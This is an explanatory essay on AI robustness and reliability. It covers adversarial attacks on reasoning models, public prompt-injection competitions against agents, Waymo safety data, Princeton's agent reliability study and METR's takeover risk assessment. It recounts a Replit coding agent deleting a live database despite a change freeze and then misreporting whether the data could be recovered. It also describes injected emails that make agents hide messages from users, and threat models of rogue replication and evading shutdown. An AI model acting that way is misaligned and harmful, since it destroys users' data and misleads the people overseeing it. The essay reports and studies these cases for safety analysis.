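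### Does more time to reason help?

Adversarial training requires some idea of what attackers will do. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, tested a defence that does not require this knowledge. The study used o1-preview and o1-mini, early reasoning models that work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers let the models use more computation on these steps, but did not train them against the attacks or give them any information about the attacks.

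In many tests, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the models did more reasoning. In one test, a model had to answer a question using a web page where an attacker had inserted instructions. With enough reasoning, the model ignored those instructions in most settings. More reasoning also makes these models better at ordinary tasks, so here capability and robustness improved together, the opposite of what Tsipras and colleagues' theorem might suggest.

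More reasoning helped little against attacks that exploited vague rules. In mathematics, it is clear whether the attacker has obtained a wrong answer, but a request for harmful information can often be reworded until it is no longer clear that answering breaks any rule. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, whom extra time helps to apply a clear law more carefully but not to repair a law full of loopholes.

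They also had 40 people try to make o1-preview break its content rules, without telling them how much reasoning the model was using. At the lowest of five reasoning settings, people needed 11 attempts on average for each success. At the highest they needed 22.6, with little difference among the three middle settings. The chance of success per attempt fell from roughly 9% to 4%. That is a real improvement, but an attacker could offset it by trying about twice as often.

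Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that more reasoning also protects smaller, openly available models, but makes them less robust if outsiders have access to the intermediate steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, for example because its developers have trained it on attacked data (adversarial training). On this account, reasoning strengthens the effect of adversarial training but can't replace it.

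One detail from Zaremba and colleagues' experiments supports the idea that weakness protects a model from attack. In some tests, models that did very little reasoning resisted an attack that succeeded once they reasoned a little more. The attacker wanted the model to give the correct answer multiplied by seven, and with so little reasoning the model probably couldn't work that out. With still more reasoning the attack failed again, this time because the model kept to its original task.

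### Agents under attack from thousands of people

Laboratory attacks may miss weaknesses that determined people would find. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute ran in March and April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their operators' rules. The agents ran on 22 leading models and used simulated tools in 44 settings, including finance, healthcare and customer support.

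More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants got every model to break every kind of rule they tested. Prompt injection was the most effective approach, succeeding in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% when participants addressed the agent directly. The organisers then tried the best attacks on 19 models, including some that participants had not attacked. Most agents broke almost every rule within 10 to 100 attempts.

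More capable models were somewhat harder to fool on average, but the relationship was too weak to rely on. The paper gives two pairs of OpenAI models as examples. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but was not correspondingly more robust. The smaller models o3-mini and o4-mini were similarly capable but differed greatly in robustness. Longer reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all.

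This last result seems to conflict with OpenAI's, but differences between the two tests could explain why. Zaremba and colleagues saw their clearest gains on tasks with precise rules, mostly against automated attacks. In the competition, people adjusted their attacks to each agent's replies. If extra reasoning mainly helps models that are already robust, as *Get RICH or Die Scaling* suggests, its effect should also vary between models.

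*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition focused on prompt injection, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025. An attack normally counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Capability and robustness were only weakly related across the 13 models, and Gemini was highly capable despite being the most vulnerable.

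The gap between 0.5% and 8.5% shows that developers can reduce the problem a great deal without making a model less capable. But even the lower rate offers limited protection to an agent that strangers can contact repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 139 attempts at the 0.5% rate, or in eight attempts at 8.5%.

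These sums are rough, because skilled participants did much better than others and some models withstood every attack in some settings. But successes accumulated at a steady rate throughout the competition. Some approaches also worked in 21 of the 41 settings and against models from several developers, so an attacker could develop an attack on one system and use it on another.

The competition was in some ways easier for attackers than a real attack would be. Participants saw the whole conversation before the agent reached their text and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But participants could not adapt an attack over several turns, as a real attacker might. Most of the models also ran with reasoning switched off, so the results are weak evidence of how much reasoning would have helped.

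### What prompt injection costs the user

In one setting from the later competition, a user asks an agent to check for urgent messages. A hostile marketing email makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The agent does both competently, and the user misses the deadline.

This kind of brittleness protects nobody, and a more skilful agent can be more useful to the outsider. The user may not find out, because although agents log their actions, Dziemian and colleagues point out that the logs are often too long and complicated for people to check effectively.

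Researchers at the companies that build these models don't claim to have solved the problem. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI compare defence against such attacks to "whack-a-mole", in which developers train against known attacks and attackers find new ones. They acknowledge that people can still break the models they tested. They also quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who said of his field in a 2024 talk that "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". Dziemian and colleagues, who include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, suggest that the shared vulnerabilities reflect a basic weakness in how models follow instructions.

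If the model can't reliably recognise hostile instructions, the people who deploy it can limit what those instructions could achieve. They might let an agent read email but not send it, require a person to approve payments, or keep the agent away from pages that strangers can edit. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues more generally that most businesses face few attacks, that robust models are expensive to train and less accurate, and that sensible system design often manages the risk more cheaply. The leaderboard figures support this for a classifier that attackers rarely target, because the lost accuracy would outweigh the added robustness.

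The argument is weaker for agents because it assumes that attacks are improbable, and anyone can send an email to an agent that reads a public inbox. Design can still limit the damage, whether or not the model is robust. But this makes the agent less useful, because every action that needs approval takes up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

The restrictions also have to cover actions that look routine. The organisers of the 2026 competition chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's normal work, such as marking a message as read. A rule that blocks only payments and outgoing mail would allow that. To stop it, the user would have to approve each change to the inbox or check the messages personally, which is the job they had given the agent.

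## Driverless taxis: where robustness brings safety and usefulness together

When a driverless taxi fails, someone may get hurt even if nobody intended harm, whereas an email agent's failure may make its user miss a deadline. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Its cars crash far less often than human drivers do on the same city streets. But they have driven past stopped school buses, into flooded streets and through freeway roadworks.

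### How often the cars crash

The largest comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo itself. It covers 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area up to June 2026.

To build the human baseline, Waymo's researchers used police crash records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drive most, because crash rates vary within a city. They also raised the human rate of injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that are not reported to police. Without this correction, the 82% reduction in the table's first row would be about 74%. They did not make this correction to the human rate of serious-injury crashes.

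| Crashes over the same distance | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes with an injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| *Injury crashes by type:* | | | |
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
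| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

These differences are too large to be luck. Rough 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the rounded counts, run from 79% to 85% for all injury crashes and from 85% to 99% for serious ones. But these intervals don't allow for errors in the human baseline. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because its cars have not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

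Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body that studies road crashes, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). They started from the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government. These include scrapes that few people would report, so the researchers read each account and counted only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years.

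The institute's summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reports that Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. They had 64 crashes that met the standard, which gives a rough interval of 59% to 75% for the reduction in crash rate compared with human drivers. The reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though there was little data. Injury crashes fell by 81% compared with human drivers, very close to Waymo's own figure.

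Critics have questioned whether the comparison is fair, partly because driverless taxis often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 28% of driverless cars' crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. The share was 44% for driverless cars with a passenger, so empty seats explained about 42% of the gap. Empty seats affect the injury figures more than the number of crashes. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82%.

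Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports another objection, that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. On this view, much of the benefit may come from automatic emergency braking, which ordinary new cars also have. Insurance data partly address this. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims for recent cars with modern safety aids. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

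### What the crash rates leave out

Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that companies can use overall safety figures as publicity that plays down rare situations and minor incidents, according to Infobae. A car can break a child-protection law thousands of times without affecting its crash rate, as long as it never hits anyone.

In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus that had its red lights flashing, close to where children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation the next month. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* reports that by December the Austin school district knew of 20 similar violations there since the start of the school year. Waymo said it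 had updated the software by November 17 to address the problem, and in December it recalled more than 3,000 vehicles.

Most of the recorded violations happened after Waymo said it had completed the update, so NHTSA opened a further inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked (Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

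Waymo's problems with freeway roadworks followed a similar course. The company began offering freeway rides in November 2025 and paused them in May 2026 after its cars entered construction zones. It recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market that had them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

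In both cases an attempted repair fixed only part of the problem, much as KataGo's developers closed one version of the trap and left others open. The taxis' remaining weakness showed up in the course of two million miles of driving a week, without any attacker searching for it.

Three cars entered the same construction zone, which also suggests a shared fault, like the blind spots that copies of one model share. But a successful repair to shared software can reach the whole fleet at once.

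None of this cancels the safety benefit on city streets, where Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that the crash comparisons exclude freeways, which account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. The comparisons therefore cannot show whether the cars are safer than people there. A collision with a road crew at freeway speed could kill several people, and a record of near misses is a reason to act before one happens.

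### Stopping as a safe failure

If a driverless car's software can't work out what to do, the car can slow down and stop. Many machines lack this option. A pilot whose controls fail in the air, for example, can't simply stop the plane. Stopping turns a possible crash into a delay, so a designer who can't remove every failure can still make many of them less harmful.

The crash data are consistent with this. In sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, Jang found that the driverless car was stationary at the moment of impact 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. When one vehicle turned into another's path, the figures were 42% and 5%. A stationary car adds no speed to a collision, although the data don't show whether stopping was the right choice in each case.

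Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often than human-driven cars, and ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often. So on city streets, frequent stopping does not seem to have moved the danger onto the drivers behind. It might on a freeway, where following traffic has less time to react and collisions are more severe.

Stopping causes problems that crash rates don't measure. The passenger doesn't arrive, the company can't use the car for another fare, and the car may be in somebody's way. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that robotaxis in San Francisco repeatedly blocked emergency vehicles and snarled traffic. A stalled taxi that delays an ambulance may harm the patient without adding to the crash rate.

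Stopping can be safe for each car but hazardous for the city when many cars have the same reason to stop. Traffic can usually get around one stopped car, but a power cut affects a whole district at once, when emergency crews may also need the roads. Waymo cars shut down in the streets during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, an incident that CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists among the service's failures.

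Pulling over to the kerb avoids blocking the road, but doing it safely requires the software to understand what has just happened. In October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, which General Motors controlled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Staying put would have been safer, but the software had misjudged the collision, so the car tried to pull over while she was still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

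A car that stops when uncertain can also request help from a person, which makes its safety depend partly on that person's answer. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that five other vehicles also passed the bus, according to federal investigators' preliminary findings.

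### Reliability in exchange for scope

A company can also prevent failures by keeping its cars away from conditions they handle badly. Waymo's taxis can do all the driving without supervision, but only under certain conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. The cities in Waymo's comparison also get little or no snow. Waymo's low crash rates are therefore evidence only about driving in those places.

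Within such limits, a system can be dependable without being able to do everything a human driver can. Limiting the area makes unusual conditions rarer and gives engineers fewer kinds of road to test, but it also limits the trips the taxis can serve. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that losing freeways could affect the taxis' routes, ride times and cost compared with Uber or Lyft. Someone who crosses Los Angeles every day may find the safer service no longer worth using.

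But a boundary on a map can't keep out everything unusual. School buses, floods and power cuts all occur on ordinary city streets. The company can choose whether to add limits on time or weather. Waymo did so in May 2026, when it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. Austin's school district also asked Waymo to stop operating there while children were getting on and off buses, until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law, but the district told CBS News that Waymo refused.

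Safety and usefulness did conflict here, because the software was not robust enough to provide both. Withdrawing the cars during busy hours would have protected children from these violations, but passengers would have lost rides. If the cars had reliably recognised school buses, this choice would have been unnecessary.

### Why the result is limited to accidents

When the danger is accidents, robustness makes a system both safer and more useful. A taxi that handles roadworks correctly is less likely to hit a worker, and its owner has a better case for returning to freeways. A taxi that understands a dark traffic light doesn't have to block the junction. At any given level of robustness, designers still have to trade off caution against service, but greater robustness reduces that trade-off.

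Robustness makes driverless taxis both safer and more useful because everyone involved wants roughly the same thing. The passenger, the company and the people on the pavement all benefit if the car completes its journey without hitting anyone, and a failure that harms one of them seldom helps another.

Safety and usefulness can conflict when someone misuses the car. If a criminal sends a driverless car to deliver a bomb, a brittle car may get stuck at roadworks and never reach the target, while a more robust one is more likely to arrive. Better crash avoidance could protect pedestrians along the way and still make the attack more likely to succeed. To prevent the attack, somebody would have to control who can send the car, inspect what it carries or be able to stop it remotely.

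A wrong goal causes a similar problem even without a criminal. Suppose a fleet's software put punctuality above police instructions. Greater skill in unusual conditions would help its cars find a way around a police roadblock. The habit of stopping when uncertain might not prevent this, because the software could be quite certain how to reach its destination. Waymo's crash record is good evidence that its cars avoid collisions on journeys that people want them to make, but it can't show how equally skilled cars would behave with a different goal.

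## Fifteen models tested for reliability as well as accuracy

A company that lets an AI agent issue refunds or edit files can rarely compare the agent's errors with those of people, as a taxi company can compare crashes. It usually has only a benchmark score, the share of test tasks that the agent completed. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested whether agents had become more reliable as those scores rose. They compared 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Accuracy rose steeply over that period, but reliability rose much less.

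### How the tests worked

The team used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA consists of questions for a general assistant that can browse the web, run code and read files. Most take several steps, and the final answer has to match a stored one. The team used the 165 questions in the validation set. In τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated airline customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. It passes if the airline's database ends up in the right state. In *Saber*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) had reported errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the other 26.

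Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. Where they could, the researchers set the model to always choose the most probable word, which removes deliberate randomness. Results still differed between runs, because small rounding differences in the calculation depend on things like how busy the server is. The researchers warn that removing deliberate randomness may make agents look more reliable than they would be in use.

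The team then varied the conditions. They had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite each instruction in five ways, with typos and half-sentences like those of real users. They renamed data fields and changed date formats. They also injected faults, such as timeouts and server errors, into 20% of the agent's tool calls.

The fault test was milder than that figure suggests, because the testing software in the published pseudocode retries a faulty call up to three times before passing the error to the agent. The three retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, so only about one fault in ten (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would reach the agent, or about 2% of all calls. The rewritten instructions were also not always equivalent to the originals. In one sample question, the agent must find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but one rewritten version mentions Paris,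 which gives away part of the answer.

The two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. The team also ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds their output back to it, and a different scaffold could change the results.

### Twelve metrics in four dimensions

Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
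|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Types of action | Whether runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How steady cost and time are from run to run |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with injected faults, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats, divided by normal accuracy |
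| | Prompts | Accuracy with reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often the agent is more confident in a success than in a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
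| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the violations that do occur |

To measure confidence, the researchers asked each agent to rate its own answer from 0 to 100 after it had finished. To measure safety, they had GPT-4o read the record of each run and judge whether the agent had broken a rule and how badly. The safety scores may therefore reflect GPT-4o's own mistakes.

Outcome consistency is the metric that comes closest to measuring random failure. An agent's score on each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that solves a task in all five runs, or in none, scores 1. One that solves it in four runs scores 0.36, and one that solves it in three scores 0.04. The agent's overall score is the average across tasks.

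In the first public version of the study, an error in the consistency formula gave every task with mixed results a score of zero. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75% in *New Paper*, an essay about that version. After several readers pointed out the mistake, the team corrected it, and the final scores run from 0.55 to 0.87, averaged over both benchmarks. Much of the inconsistency in the early figures therefore came from the faulty formula.

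Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score standing for predictability. The researchers report safety separately.

### What improved and what did not

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* website lists the detailed results, including each agent's average over the two benchmarks. Accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability produced only small improvements in reliability.

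That comparison makes the gap look wider than it is, because even a very weak agent earns a high reliability score by failing in the same way every time. Comparing distances from a perfect score is fairer. Between the worst and best agents, the failure rate fell by about three-quarters, from 83% to 20%, and the shortfall in reliability fell by more than half, from 0.31 to 0.13. The six most accurate agents were also the six most reliable.

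Still, more accurate agents are not always more reliable. On GAIA, two agents had the same overall reliability, 0.82, but one had an accuracy of 25.7% and the other 76.2%, so an employer would be unlikely to find them equally useful.

The table compares three models, using the tracker's results for GAIA and its τ-bench results for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
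|---|---|---|---|
| **GAIA** | | | |
| Accuracy | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Calibration | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| **τ-bench** | | | |
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Prompt robustness | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
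| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Compliance | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

A Princeton University team reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. The team also tested GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, but the table gives results for the version without it.

Small differences in the τ-bench rows mean little. The percentages correspond to 78 runs, which suggests three runs of each task rather than the planned five. If so, Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on seven of the 26 tasks, GPT-5.2 on six, and GPT-5.5, released two years after Claude 3 Haiku, on five.

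Calibration improved most clearly. Early models often gave wrong answers with high confidence, while the confidence of recent models is much closer to their success rate. But a well-calibrated model's confidence may not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. An agent that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its ratings can't help anyone decide which answers to check.

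Discrimination measures that second ability, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where the most accurate agent (79.2%) had the lowest discrimination score of the 15 (0.57). A company that used this agent for such questions could not safely limit its checks to the answers the agent was unsure about.

**Rule-breaking** fell sharply in the newer models. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku followed all the rules only 36% of the time, compared with about 95% for the two newer models. The rules required an agent to verify customers' identities, make no changes without permission, charge and refund the right amounts, and resist attempts to talk it out of company policy. The most common violation across the models was charging or refunding the wrong amount. As with driverless taxis, greater capability came with fewer harmful accidents.

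**Robustness** to faults and changed formats was high for most models, but the fault test was mild, so that result is less impressive. Reworded instructions caused more trouble, especially on GAIA. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA kept only 77% of its accuracy when the team reworded the questions, which would take it from 68.5% to about 53%. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a slight misreading can lead an agent to run the wrong web search, whereas an airline's booking system allows only a few valid actions. An agent may therefore be fragile in open-ended work even if it seems robust in a tightly structured job.

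### Why a better agent can be less consistent

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On GAIA, GPT-5.5's consistency score of 0.60 means that it had mixed results on at least 40% of tasks, compared with at most 25% for Claude 3 Haiku.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more from run to run. Agents in general tended to take the same types of action each time, but in a different order. This makes their work harder to audit even when the result is correct.

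Another explanation is that a weak model looks consistent partly because it nearly always fails. Because of how outcome consistency is calculated, an agent with average accuracy a can't score below (2a − 1)², however its successes are spread over the tasks. That minimum is 0.55 at Claude 3 Haiku's 12.9% accuracy and 0.07 at GPT-5.5's 62.8%.

The averages over both benchmarks fit this explanation. The four agents with the highest outcome consistency all have an accuracy above 74%. The fifth most consistent is Claude 3 Haiku, the least accurate of all, and the least consistent agent succeeded 50.3% of the time. Inconsistency may therefore occur mainly in agents of middling accuracy, which can do many tasks but haven't mastered them.

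When a better agent starts to succeed occasionally at a harmful task that weaker agents always failed, its results are less consistent than theirs, and its brittleness offers less protection. A drop in consistency on a dangerous task would therefore be a warning sign, even though an employer would still call the agent unreliable.

### Why safety stays out of the overall score

The researchers leave safety out of the average because a good average would hide rare but severe failures. An agent might behave safely 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. They argue that a company should treat any decline in safety as a reason not to deploy an agent, whatever its other scores. According to an earlier edition of the tracker, safety is also a different kind of property because it concerns broken rules, not how dependably an agent does its task. Princeton University makes the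 same separation in its results.

But the safety score has the same weakness on a smaller scale. It equals 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations, where low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks.

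GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 for safety on τ-bench. Its compliance figure corresponds to violations in five of 78 runs, and their average severity of 0.6 means at least one was of high severity. An airline would want to know what happened in that run before letting the agent handle refunds.

High scores on all four dimensions would not show that an agent was safe in the wider sense. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user never intended. Making such an agent more reliable would only make it better at pursuing those goals. They also did not test deliberate attacks, so an agent with high scores could still be vulnerable to prompt injection.

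### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

An agent that never failed would also be perfectly consistent, and it could correctly report complete confidence in every answer. One might therefore argue that developers should just keep raising accuracy and don't need to measure reliability separately.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent, but say that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. Two agents with the same accuracy below 100% can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose one always solves the same 60% of tasks, while the other has a 60% chance of solving each task. An employer can learn which tasks to give the first agent and keep the rest for people, but can't divide the work this way with the second.

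A criminal who can retry might prefer the second agent, because it has about a 94% chance of completing any given task at least once in three independent attempts, while the first agent can never do 40% of the tasks.

In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that an agent doing high-stakes work unsupervised would need to be between 99.9% and 99.999% accurate before its unpredictability stopped mattering. They doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach that level. They acknowledge that if reliability kept improving linearly, it would reach 100% in about three years. But they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the one before, so going from 99% to 99.9% would take as much effort as going from 90% to 99%.

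The study's benchmarks can't settle this, because showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in a thousand tries would take about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. The newest model in the study dates from May 2026, so the results may not apply to later models.

The researchers also accept that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time, for example, would not be very useful.

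### Work that a person checks and work that nobody checks

Unreliability does more harm when nobody checks an agent's work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish augmentation, in which an agent assists a person who reviews its output, from automation, in which the agent's output is final. They argue that coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because programmers could reject bad suggestions. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant, but they consider it unacceptable for automation.

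Because such an agent's failures are unpredictable, a person has to check all of its work, so it saves time only if checking takes less than its success rate times the length of the job. Suppose a job takes a person an hour, checking the agent's version takes ten minutes, and the person has to redo the 10% of jobs that the agent gets wrong. The average job then takes 16 minutes. If checking takes 50 minutes, the average rises to 56 minutes, and the agent saves only four.

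People who use AI seem to feel this burden. Rabanser and colleagues cite *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), a global study by Huang, Carter and colleagues at Anthropic. The most common concern in the study was unreliability, which included both the mistakes and the work of checking for them. The study covered AI use in general, so it is only indirect evidence about agents in workplaces.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest in their essay that unreliability may be one reason agents have had little visible effect on employment despite rapid progress on benchmarks. This supports the premise that brittleness makes AI systems less useful, though they mention other possible causes and don't test this one.

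Human review doesn't catch everything. The remote worker who told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals was there to prevent that kind of mistake. But without a reviewer, every failure takes effect. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to a US government standards body, gives the example of an airline's AI agent that approves a refund in three of five identical cases and refuses it in the other two. The airline then can't enforce its policy evenly and may face legal claims, although nobody has attacked the system. The submission argues that organisations should treat such unreliability as a security threat in itself, and that the ability to undo an agent's actions matters most where nobody checks them first.

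In July 2025 an AI coding agent from Replit, which runs a platform for building software, deleted a customer's live database. The user had ordered a freeze on changes, and the agent's instructions forbade the deletion. The agent then gave false information about whether the data could be recovered. Replit's chief executive apologised.

The agent's unreliability did not prevent the harm, because the agent was capable of deleting a database but failed to obey an instruction. Obeying a freeze is simpler than choosing a safe place to stop a driverless car, since the agent only has to leave the data alone.

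Rabanser and colleagues believe that suitable tests could have revealed the weakness before release, for example by checking whether the agent still obeyed the ban when testers worded it differently. That is easier to say in hindsight, because tests can miss rare failures. Running all 26 τ-bench tasks five times takes 130 runs. If an agent does something this destructive once in a thousand runs, 130 runs have only about a 12% chance of showing it.

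A company doesn't need to find every such failure in advance if it limits what the agent can do. The agent was able to delete the database, so the ban was evidently only an instruction. Without permission to delete live data, it could not have done this, however badly it followed instructions. Removing that permission would barely reduce an agent's usefulness in a job that rarely requires deletions, but an agent used to clean up old records would need the permission that makes it dangerous.

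## A risk assessment that counted on unreliability

Withholding permission from an agent protects a database however skilled the agent is. Some risk assessments have relied on a weaker barrier, the agent's own limitations, to prevent the largest harms people fear from AI. In November 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, judged that a new OpenAI model and its likely successors over the next six months posed very little risk of an AI takeover. Part of its reasoning was that such agents failed too often at long tasks.

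### Inability arguments

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe how a developer could justify putting an advanced AI system into use. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths, in the setting where people will use it. They sort the arguments it can contain into four types:

- **Inability:** the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power.
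- **Control:** the system could not cause one because of measures such as monitoring.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause one, but it consistently behaves as its developers intend.
- **Deference:** credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe.

They expect developers to rely on these types in this order as AI systems become more powerful. An inability argument usually has three main steps:

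1. A red team, whose members play the part of attackers, works out how the system or its users could cause a catastrophe if nothing restricted them.
2. The red team designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that can't do them can't carry out those plans either.
3. Engineers train the system specifically to do the proxy tasks, and it still can't.

The developer must also show that this training would have brought out the ability if it existed, that the system will stay incapable while people use it, and that the red team is nearly as good as real attackers at finding dangerous plans. Clymer and colleagues think the last claim is hard to justify, because outsiders may combine the model with better scaffolds than the red team thought of.

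Unreliability does not fit neatly into this scheme, since an agent that completes a proxy task one time in three is able to do it. Its failures support a safety argument only if someone can show that the harmful plan needs more successes in a row than the agent can manage, or that a single failure would reveal the plan.

### What METR measured and projected

METR considered two developments that could lead to an AI takeover. One is AI R&D automation, in which AI makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast or otherwise causes a rapid rise in capability. The other is rogue replication, in which an AI system can acquire and keep the resources it needs to run independently of people, and can evade shutdown. METR reasoned that takeover is unlikely if AI systems can do neither, though it acknowledged there might be other routes. It did not assess whether the model had harmful goals or whether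 criminals could misuse it.

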